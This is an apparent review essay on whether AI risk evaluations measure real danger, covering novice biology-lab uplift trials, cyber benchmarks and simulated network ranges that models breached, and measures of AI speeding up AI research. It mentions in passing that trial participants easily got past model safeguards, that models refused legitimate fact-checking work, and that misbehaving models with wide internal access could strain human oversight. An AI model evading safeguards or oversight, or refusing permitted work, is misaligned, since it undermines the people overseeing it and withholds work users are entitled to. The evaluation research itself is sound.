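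*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes VCT as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material. Beam's result also omits the 172 questions that need an image, more than half of the test.

To write a troubleshooting question, an expert must first notice that something went wrong, decide which details matter and describe them in technical terms. A novice at the bench has to do all of this before asking a model for help, then judge whether the reply is right and carry it out by hand. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, makes a similar point about tests in which a model finds errors planted in published protocols. Success on these tests is not direct evidence that the model can help someone whose experiment has failed, because a planted error is in the text, while the cause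 of a failed experiment may be something the user never thought to mention.

Evaluators are also running out of questions that distinguish new models from one another. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that scores on the public benchmarks used by eight AI companies have rapidly approached the maximum. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that many individual tasks are no longer informative, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real risk. Only laboratory work can show whether those tasks are the ones that hold people back.

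### A trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran the largest public trial of this question, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The filters that normally block dangerous requests were switched off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using such models.

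The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five harmless tasks: accurate pipetting, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. Together these resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The organisers supplied a laboratory and set a goal for each task but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

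| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, five with the internet alone and four with models. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest, and the model group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in growing cells was significant (80% with models against 63% with the internet alone). But dropping people after random assignment can unbalance the groups, and the researchers made several secondary comparisons, including this one, without adjusting for how many they made.

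### More progress, no more completions

Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, from starting a task to finishing it, and counted how many people in each group reached each step. The model group was ahead at every step except the final step of assembling DNA.

This is weaker evidence than 21 separate wins would be, because the same people attempted all four tasks and had to pass the earlier steps of a task to reach the later ones. A lead at the start of a task therefore tends to reappear at every later step. An analysis that treats each person's furthest step as a single result gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

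Some of the early steps also required very little, such as reporting that one had started or requesting any materials, correct or not. In the DNA assembly task, the model group made its first requests sooner than the internet group but requested the correct materials at about the same rate. An evaluator who used the first request as a proxy would have found uplift, although the models had mostly helped people get started.

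Completion requires all three core tasks, and the models helped more with some than with others. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. To assemble DNA, they needed the models to analyse genetic sequences and recommend specific materials, and the models often got these wrong. In the internet group, nine people produced the virus and five of them completed all three tasks. In the model group, 14 produced it but only four completed all three. Participants had to grow cells before they could attempt the virus, so DNA assembly presumably stopped the other ten.

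With such small numbers, the contrast could be chance. But it would also fit with DNA assembly being a bottleneck that the models did little to relieve, in which case the result could soon be out of date. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems with specialised biology training make significantly fewer errors in sequence analysis. A real attacker could also take longer than eight weeks, and more time might have turned some of the extra progress into completions.

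### What nine completions can exclude

The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate.

The trial is more informative about large absolute effects. When Hong and colleagues planned it, they assumed that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would complete the core tasks. The interval around the observed difference ends at 7 percentage points in the models' favour, which gives good grounds for rejecting the 21-point difference they had assumed. The trial could not settle whether models double a small chance of success, because so few people in the internet group succeeded that it had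 only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The researchers later fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It estimates that access to AI models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and puts the probability of a positive effect at about 86%. Combining the tasks makes the estimate more precise, but it assumes that AI has broadly similar effects on each of them. The apparent failure at DNA assembly is a reason to doubt that assumption.

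The figure of 1.42 also describes a single task, and a modest effect on each task could produce a larger effect on a whole attack. If an attacker had to succeed at three independent tasks, and a model multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.42, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of 2.9. In the trial, however, success at one task was far from independent of success at another, and the researchers' estimate for the core sequence is only 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

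A real attacker could do worse or better than the participants. An attacker would also have to find a laboratory and materials and join the tasks into one project, and the trial's DNA task was easier than the real work. But the participants could not study between sessions or ask another person for advice, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to a model. More practice with the models might not have helped, since heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

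### The Los Alamos pilot

An earlier, much smaller trial found weak evidence of a benefit. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model completed the three-day task, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

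After a second attempt, four of the five people with the model had succeeded. The paper reports one more success in the internet group, which would bring that group's total to two, but it gives the total as three. Scientists also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates don't measure what novices could do unaided.

The pilot's advice on design is more useful than its results. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that people attempt each stage of a procedure even if they failed the stage before. Active Site's trial instead let people try to produce the virus only if they had grown cells. The model group had a higher success rate at producing the virus partly because more of its members qualified to try. Among those who qualified, 26% of the model group and 21% of the internet group succeeded, a smaller gap than the 18% and 12% in the table. Even these rates are not fully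 comparable, because the people who qualified in one group may have differed from those who qualified in the other. If the organisers had given everyone ready-grown cells, they could have measured the model's effect on virus production directly.

### Why novices did so much better on paper

Zhang and colleagues tested novices with mostly the same generation of models, but on written and computer-based tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered questions from several tests, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds worked on longer coding and design problems, usually one problem per person. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

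Novices got just over 17% of answers right with models and about 5% without them, so their accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half. The paper's headline figure is that they were 4.16 times as accurate, but 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio. The paper labels the interval around it (2.63 to 6.87) as an interval for an odds ratio, and an odds ratio of 4.16 would raise 5% to about 18%.

Novices scored 5% on VCT without models and 28% with them, compared with 22% for virologists. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10% without models and 41% with them, compared with 31% for experts. The models usually scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, models alone scored 49%, while novices using them scored 25%, below the experts' 33%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic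 questions, on which novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. A few participants had found questions from that test online, which may have contributed to the novices' higher score.

On most of these tests, the novices seem to have passed on, with some losses, answers that the models could have given alone. Copying a correct answer earns full marks on a written test, but in a laboratory the user still has to use the answer to produce living cells or a working piece of DNA.

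The two studies are compatible because Zhang and colleagues measured the quality of people's answers, while Hong and colleagues measured what people could make. A model can greatly improve the answers but do little for the finished work if it also depends on manual skill and on recognising bad advice. In this comparison, the written score behaves like a poor surrogate endpoint.

The choice of baseline may also matter. In a long virology design problem, Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the key research paper, and the models' advantage disappeared. Participants scored 53% with models and 58% without. The evidence is weak, because the human participants' instructions lacked a required section and some models refused to help. But if the result is right, part of the uplift on other tasks may have come from help finding information, which a determined person could eventually find without AI.

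Decisions about safeguards have nonetheless had to rely on written evidence. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's own trials found that its models gave novices notable help in acquiring biological weapons, and this contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic released the model before the laboratory trial began, so the trial's null result doesn't make that decision a mistake.

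How much models help people in practice also depends on whether their safeguards work. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 90% of participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. A year later, Turner (2026) asked AI agents to check the facts in the manuscript of his review, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, and nearly every model he tried refused at some point. Those refusals blocked legitimate work, but they don't show that the safeguards would stop someone trying to evade them.

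### What forecasters expected

Before the laboratory trial's results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Parry, Williams and colleagues report the forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table shows the median forecasts for completing the core tasks.

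| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest from the actual completion rates, perhaps because they underestimate how much of their own skill they use without thinking about it. But they also expected the smallest proportional benefit from AI. Their median forecasts imply that models would multiply the success rate by 1.3, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling. The groups were small and the differences between them uncertain, so these results are weak evidence for trusting one kind of forecaster over another.

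Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters for the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. After the forecasters learned the trial's results, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

The forecasters then considered hypothetical results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of the model group and only 5% of the internet group succeeded, their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.7%, about twice as high as before. If half of the model group succeeded, it was 1.3%. These answers form a rough curve relating laboratory success to harm, like the curves that Murray and colleagues build from benchmark tasks. The estimated risk rises much more slowly than laboratory success,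 probably partly because the survey's definition of an outbreak includes accidental releases, which may have little to do with what novices can do. The curve is also based only on the opinions of forecasters who had just misjudged the original trial.

The forecasters expected 7% of the model group to complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial that could test the 2026 prediction. One of the 2025 trial's researchers wrote for METR that four people worked on it for over a year, and that companies released four new frontier models while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions.

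Like the Frontier Model Forum, he favours running such trials periodically, and suggests about two a year, with benchmarks covering the models released in between. This could work for a model that people reach through a company's servers, because the company can tighten its safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, but it can't do so for a model people have already downloaded.

### Whose uplift matters?

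All of these laboratory trials recruited novices, and researchers disagree about whether novices are the right people to study.

The argument for studying novices is that there are many of them and that lack of skill is what has held them back. Suppose one person in a million would try to kill large numbers of people with a pathogen. A country of 300 million would then have 300 such people, but its 200,000 biologists with doctorates would include only 0.2 on average. The two groups would pose equal risk only if a biologist were 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice.

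A long chain of steps can cancel this advantage in numbers. If the biologist is two and a half times as likely to succeed at each of eight independent steps, the biologist is about 1,500 times as likely to complete all eight. The people behind past attacks were also often trained. Members with graduate degrees led the biological weapons programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and US investigators concluded that a senior biodefence researcher had carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks.

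The main reason to study experts is that a model could give them dangerous help well before a trial with undergraduates detects anything. In CSIS's ladder comparison, trained people are missing only a few rungs, and they can also ask precise questions and notice when an answer is wrong. A developer who waits for novices to succeed could therefore add safeguards too late.

The published trials with trained people used written tasks. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic found larger effects with later models. Its 2025 system card (a safety report published with a model) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a virus reconstruction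 task on which PhD-level biologists did 1.97 times as well with the model as with the internet alone. In a 33-person trial described in the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, experts using models scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks, compared with 0.37 for those using only the internet. No plan in that trial was fully workable.

These trials also measure only written answers, but this matters less when the user is an expert. An expert can judge a plan and already knows how to carry out most of it, so a better plan is more likely to lead to better laboratory work. The same rise in a written score is therefore stronger evidence of danger for trained biologists than for novices.

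The 2025 laboratory trial does not settle the dispute. Hong and colleagues checked whether models gave more help with growing cells to participants with more biology experience, and found no sign of it. But all of the participants had relatively little experience, so the result is weak evidence about people with years of practice. People with partial training, such as biology students who have spent a year in a laboratory, may deserve the most attention, because there are far more of them than virologists and they have much less to learn than novices.

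Trials with experts would be harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit and differ widely in experience, which makes it hard to form two comparable groups. Researchers could instead compare each expert's results on two similar tasks, one with a model and one without. For established procedures, this could work with a few dozen people. To test whether models help experts design something new, researchers would also have to define success for work nobody has done before. They would need much stricter oversight too, because the work itself could be dangerous.

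## Which measurements track the ability to carry out a cyberattack?

Cyber evaluators can simulate the target outcome much more closely than biologists can. They can build a copy of a company network, let a model attack it, and reset it for another attempt. The outcome is also easy to describe. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical level is to start from a broad goal, work out a new way of attacking well-defended targets, and carry out the whole attack. Most cyber tests cover only part of this capability.

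| Test | What the model has to do | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Recall facts about security | Using them on a working system |
| Isolated puzzles, such as Cybench | Exploit a flaw that someone planted | Linking many steps, staying unnoticed |
| Bug-finding tasks, such as BountyBench | Find, exploit or repair flaws in real software | The rest of the attack |
| Simulated networks | Carry an attack through to a goal | Usually, defenders who respond |

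Since 2023, AISI has moved down this list from questioning models in a chat window to capture-the-flag challenges and then simulated networks, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The gap between knowing how to carry out an attack and being able to do it is probably narrower here than in biology, because a model can type commands itself and doesn't need a novice to do the physical work. But that is also a reason to go beyond questions, since an evaluator can give the model a computer and see what it does.

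Cybench ranks its capture-the-flag challenges by *first-solve time*, which is how long the fastest human team took. This ties a model's score only loosely to human effort, because the fastest of many strong teams is quicker than an ordinary professional. Cybench also no longer separates the best models. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first to complete every task. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a similar claim from David Slater, who co-founded a company that sells AI security testing and said his agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

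BountyBench is closer to real attacks. Its tasks come from real software whose owners paid outsiders for reporting flaws, and an agent must find, exploit or repair a flaw. Real programs are larger and messier than puzzles, and the payment gives some idea of how serious each flaw was. But an attacker who has found a flaw must still reach a victim who runs the software and do something harmful once inside. Descriptions of the flaws are also public, so a model may have seen them in training.

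The security company Irregular avoids that last problem by having models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". How difficult people find a task does not reliably predict whether a model can solve it. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which may be chance but casts doubt on Murray and colleagues' assumption that a model able to solve a hard task can solve all the easier ones.

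### Steps completed and attacks completed

A *cyber range* is a simulated network in which people or models practise attacks. AISI's best-known one, The Last Ones, imitates a small company, and the model's goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack takes 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

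In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

Most of the gap of about six steps between these averages comes from the three runs in which Mythos Preview completed the attack. Ten attempts at an average of 22 steps make about 220 steps. The three complete attempts account for 96 of them, so the other seven averaged just under 18, only about two steps further than Opus 4.6 typically got. A model that stopped at step 22 every time would have the same average as Mythos Preview but would never steal anything.

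The rate of full completion is also much more sensitive to reliability than the average number of steps completed. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard and a run ends at the first failure. A model that succeeds at each step 96.3% of the time finishes 30% of its runs and completes 18 steps on average. If its success rate per step rises to 98.4%, it finishes 60% of its runs, but its average rises only to 25 steps.

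If a skilled person can step in when the agent gets stuck, the evaluator needs to know where it got stuck, which neither the completion rate nor the average shows. An agent that reliably completes the first 20 steps may save an expert a day's work even if it never finishes.

A failure early in the chain can also hide ability at later steps. AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, covers industrial control systems. Mythos Preview failed it in April because it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the result isn't evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. The Active Site trial had the same problem, because people who couldn't grow cells never got to try producing the virus. In a range, evaluators can easily fix this by starting some runs beyond the obstacle.

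By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. The earlier version of Mythos Preview had also finished The Last Ones three times, but with so few runs, the rise to six is weak evidence of improvement. Two equally good versions would produce a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour nearly a fifth of the time. The first completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely. Anthropic had not released a new model in between, so an evaluator who tests only at launch could miss a change like this.

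Isolated puzzles would have shown much less of the difference between models. UC Today points out that Mythos Preview solved more than 85% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks, about the same as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. The measured lag between models that anyone can download and the best closed ones also depends on the test. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives a headline lag of four months, but about seven months on The Last Ones. A government estimating how soon such attacks will become widely available would get quite different answers from the two figures.

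### What a computing budget hides

Evaluators give an agent a token budget, which limits how much it may read and write. Until late 2025, the size of the budget made little difference in cyber tests because most models got stuck early. AISI and Irregular then gave newer models much larger budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let the models solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

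A later study, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, reports that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises with the time a skilled person would take to do it. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are the ones most like a real attack. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models also make better use of a large budget than older ones, so a small budget makes progress look slower than it is.

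A model's score at a fixed token budget is a lower bound on what it could score on the same test with more tokens, as long as it solved the tasks without cheating. The bound may be very loose. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon on cyber tasks from about two hours to 14 hours.

Attackers could easily afford the larger budget. AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Evaluators have to pay more because they run many tasks and make several attempts at each.

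AISI's remedy is to report a curve of success against token budget instead of a single score. If the curve is flat by the end, more tokens would probably not have helped, so a low score is better evidence of low ability. If it is still rising, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, as it can in cyber tasks by testing whether an exploit works. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

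Irregular proposes a measure that bears more directly on an attacker's decision. *Cost per success* is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a $2 run succeeds one time in a hundred and a longer $10 run succeeds one time in five, each success costs $200 with the $2 runs and $50 with the $10 runs, so an attacker should choose the $10 runs. Beyond some budget per run, the cost per success rises again because agents spend tokens on runs that have already gone wrong. The minimum cost per success could be used directly in the kind of cost analysis that Rodriguez and colleagues proposed, although it still covers only the tasks in the test.

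### How fast is the time horizon growing?

AISI estimates a cyber time horizon from its isolated tasks, at an 80% success rate and a budget of 2.5 million tokens. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models doubled every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, which means the horizon grows nearly sixfold in a year rather than nearly threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then had horizons well above both trends. AISI said in May that it could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

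The 4.7-month doubling time doesn't depend on any one model, since leaving out each in turn gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Other estimates are similar. AISI calculates 4.2 months for software tasks from METR's data, and The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate cyber study by Lyptus Research found 5.7 months since 2024.

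But the estimate depends heavily on the token limit. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI kept the lower limit to compare models over time, and because without it the best models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, the suite is nearly too easy to measure the best models. Only six of its tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI had also timed few experts on those long tasks, so the horizon is least certain for the strongest models.

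A time horizon measured on isolated tasks is a useful warning that models are improving quickly and that last year's tests need replacing. But it is an aggregate measure, and none of the tasks involves crossing a defended network.

### From benchmark scores to damage

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI tried to calculate harm from test results. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025) applied their method to nine kinds of attack, including ransomware from organised criminals and the disruption of infrastructure by more capable groups. For each, it estimated the yearly damage without AI, with the best AI of the time, and with AI that reliably solves every task in Cybench or BountyBench.

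The best AI of the time raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and AI that saturated the benchmarks raised it significantly further. None of the four factors (the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per success) accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, and AI did not consistently favour either skilled or unskilled attackers. A test that measures only the chance of success would therefore miss much of the estimated increase.

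Murray and colleagues also compared 14 categories of attacker activity. AI raised the chance of success most in three: getting into a network, running malicious code there, and doing the final damage. In Rodriguez and colleagues' survey, preparation and research on the target took the largest average shares of an attack's cost. The two results are compatible because they measure different things, but evaluators would build different tests depending on which study they used to set priorities.

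The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and their method supports this caution. Nine human experts estimated the uplift for one scenario. For the other eight, the researchers used language models playing experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the language models gave a lower total risk than the human experts, and the difference grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. If the human experts were closer to the truth, the other eight estimates are too low. The human experts also disagreed widely about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, and much less about probabilities.

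A deeper weakness is that the risk models used scores on Cybench or BountyBench as a proxy for every factor, including social engineering (deceiving people into giving an attacker access), which neither benchmark tests. Experts had to judge from an AI model's results on technical puzzles how well it would lie to an employee, or how many more criminals it would attract. These judgments rely on the usual correlation between skills, which training a model specifically in security work or persuasion could break.

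The benchmarks also saturated quickly. Within months of the report, Mythos Preview had completed every Cybench task at least once. If two later models both reliably solve every Cybench task, this method gives them the same estimated risk on that benchmark, however much they differ in their ability to attack a real network.

### Do ranges overstate the danger?

The usual objection to cyber ranges is that real targets are better defended. The Last Ones has no defenders, few of the security tools that companies normally run, and no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also starts with access to the network. AISI acknowledges these limits, and concluded in April only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it could already reach.

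An attacker's completion rate on an undefended range can be very different from its rate against active defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) first tested an AI attacker on an undefended company network. In its better session, the attacker took just over four hours to gain full control of 11 of the 13 machines it had discovered. When the study added AI defenders to its exercises, the attacker captured none of its targets in some set-ups.

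AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, tests part of the objection. It has much stronger security than The Last Ones, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the designers planted no route for an attacker to find. The range took five months to build, and two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it. The results were published on 1 December 2026. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that an unrelated fault didn't interrupt. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

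The step from Sol to GPT-6 Astra looked much smaller on other tests. Sol nearly completed The Last Ones, and the average success rate on Irregular's end-to-end scenarios rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. On Zero Energy, the success rate rose from zero for Sol to 100% of completed runs for Astra. A single hard range produces a jump like this because a model either gets past the hardest obstacle or doesn't. The result is informative about that obstacle, but earlier results on the range gave little warning of Astra's success, and the range now can't distinguish Astra from a more capable model.

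Stronger security controls were evidently not enough to stop these models. But Zero Energy had only automated protection on its machines, with no security team, human or AI, to investigate alarms and respond, and that may be the most important part of resistance. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits: AISI had switched off one important protection because it didn't work well in the simulation, the network was small, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in, though they still had no passwords. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, which an attacker using the public versions would have to get round.

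AISI nevertheless calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", a phrase quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It argues that better tools, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could all improve the results. This is right about the models' skill but not about their success against a similar company, because the configuration error and the missing security team both made the task easier than a real attack. Small budgets and weak elicitation make a score understate what a model can do, while missing defenders make that ability look more useful against real targets than it is, and the two errors may not cancel.

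A test score can overstate the danger because real targets defend themselves, or understate it because the AI was given a small budget. Which error matters more depends on the victim. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review Zero Energy's design, said the result was no proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. If a company has weak security and nobody watching its alarms, trusting a low score from a small budget would be the more dangerous mistake. But even a perfect score on Zero Energy wouldn't show whether the AI could evade the security team at a bank that is monitored all night.

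Time may be the most useful thing to measure next. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A team that noticed the intrusion in the first hour could have cut off either model long before it finished, but a company that checks its alarms weekly would have stopped neither. Evaluators don't yet know how soon these attacks would have been detected. They could find out by running the same model on the same network with and without a defending team, and recording when the team first notices the attack and how far it has got by then. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, and to start the next version of Zero Energy from two positions, one outside the network and one inside.

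## What shows that AI is speeding up AI research?

The target outcome here is how much faster AI capabilities advance because AI does part of the research. If a developer makes an advance in six months that would have taken twelve without AI, AI has doubled the pace. Evaluators can't observe the twelve months, so they have to estimate them from evidence such as code, experiments, staff surveys and the scores of each new model.

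Developers treat faster AI research as a danger threshold because of what could follow from it, although it harms nobody by itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes the worry that an AI system might automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. AI research is one of those fields. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, add that sudden jumps in capability would leave less time to build safeguards, and that a developer slightly ahead of its rivals could end up far ahead. The models doing the research would also need wide access to the company's code and training systems. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues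 (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, point out that this access increases the damage a misbehaving model could do, and that the speed of the work could strain human oversight.

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines its Critical level for AI self-improvement by either of two criteria. The leading indicator is a research agent that outperforms human scientists. The lagging indicator is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

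### Code, leadership and time horizons

Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its shared codebase) in May 2026, and Google has given a figure of 75%. Both companies calculated these figures themselves, and the figures are less certain than they look. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* give different figures in their headlines for the same Anthropic publication.

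The share of code written by AI doesn't show whether AI replaced human work or added to it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If Claude wrote 80% of the lines merged in that quarter, it wrote more than six lines for every line that an engineer merged in 2024, so most of its code was additional. Some of that additional code may have made useful experiments possible, and some may have had little value.

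Anthropic's research index is closer to the target outcome. It estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision, which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models as raters. This share, too, can rise while the pace of progress stays the same. If the staff complete 100 units of work as before and Claude leads 35 extra units, its share is 26%, whether the extra work improves the next model or produces results nobody uses. If Claude instead took over the quarter of the work that was holding up everything else, the same 26% would reflect a large speed-up.

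METR's time horizon measures what a model can do alone. METR determines how long skilled people take to do each task in a set of mostly software tasks, then runs the model on the same tasks. It fits an S-shaped curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and its odds of success halve whenever a task doubles in length. The model would succeed on 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks, and it would reach 80% only on tasks of half an hour or less.

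| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

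The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and a correction in March lowered METR's estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In the January data, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks and did not regard its June 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as robust, so the measure no longer gives usable readings for the most capable models.

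The tasks also leave out much of what researchers do. They come with a clear goal and usually a quick way to check the answer, whereas researchers have to decide which problem is worth solving, wait for experiments to run on scarce chips, and interpret ambiguous results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring the speedup takes direct evidence from inside companies.

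### From faster coding to faster research

The cost-share formula used earlier for cyberattacks also works for time. If one part of the work takes a given share of the total time and becomes faster, then

*overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − share + share / speed-up of that part)*.

Suppose coding is 30% of research time and AI makes it ten times faster. Coding then takes 3% of the original time and the other work still takes 70%, so research takes 73% as long as before and goes about 1.37 times as fast. Even if coding became instantaneous, research would go only 1.43 times as fast. For a tenfold speedup in coding to double the pace of research, coding would have to be about 56% of research time.

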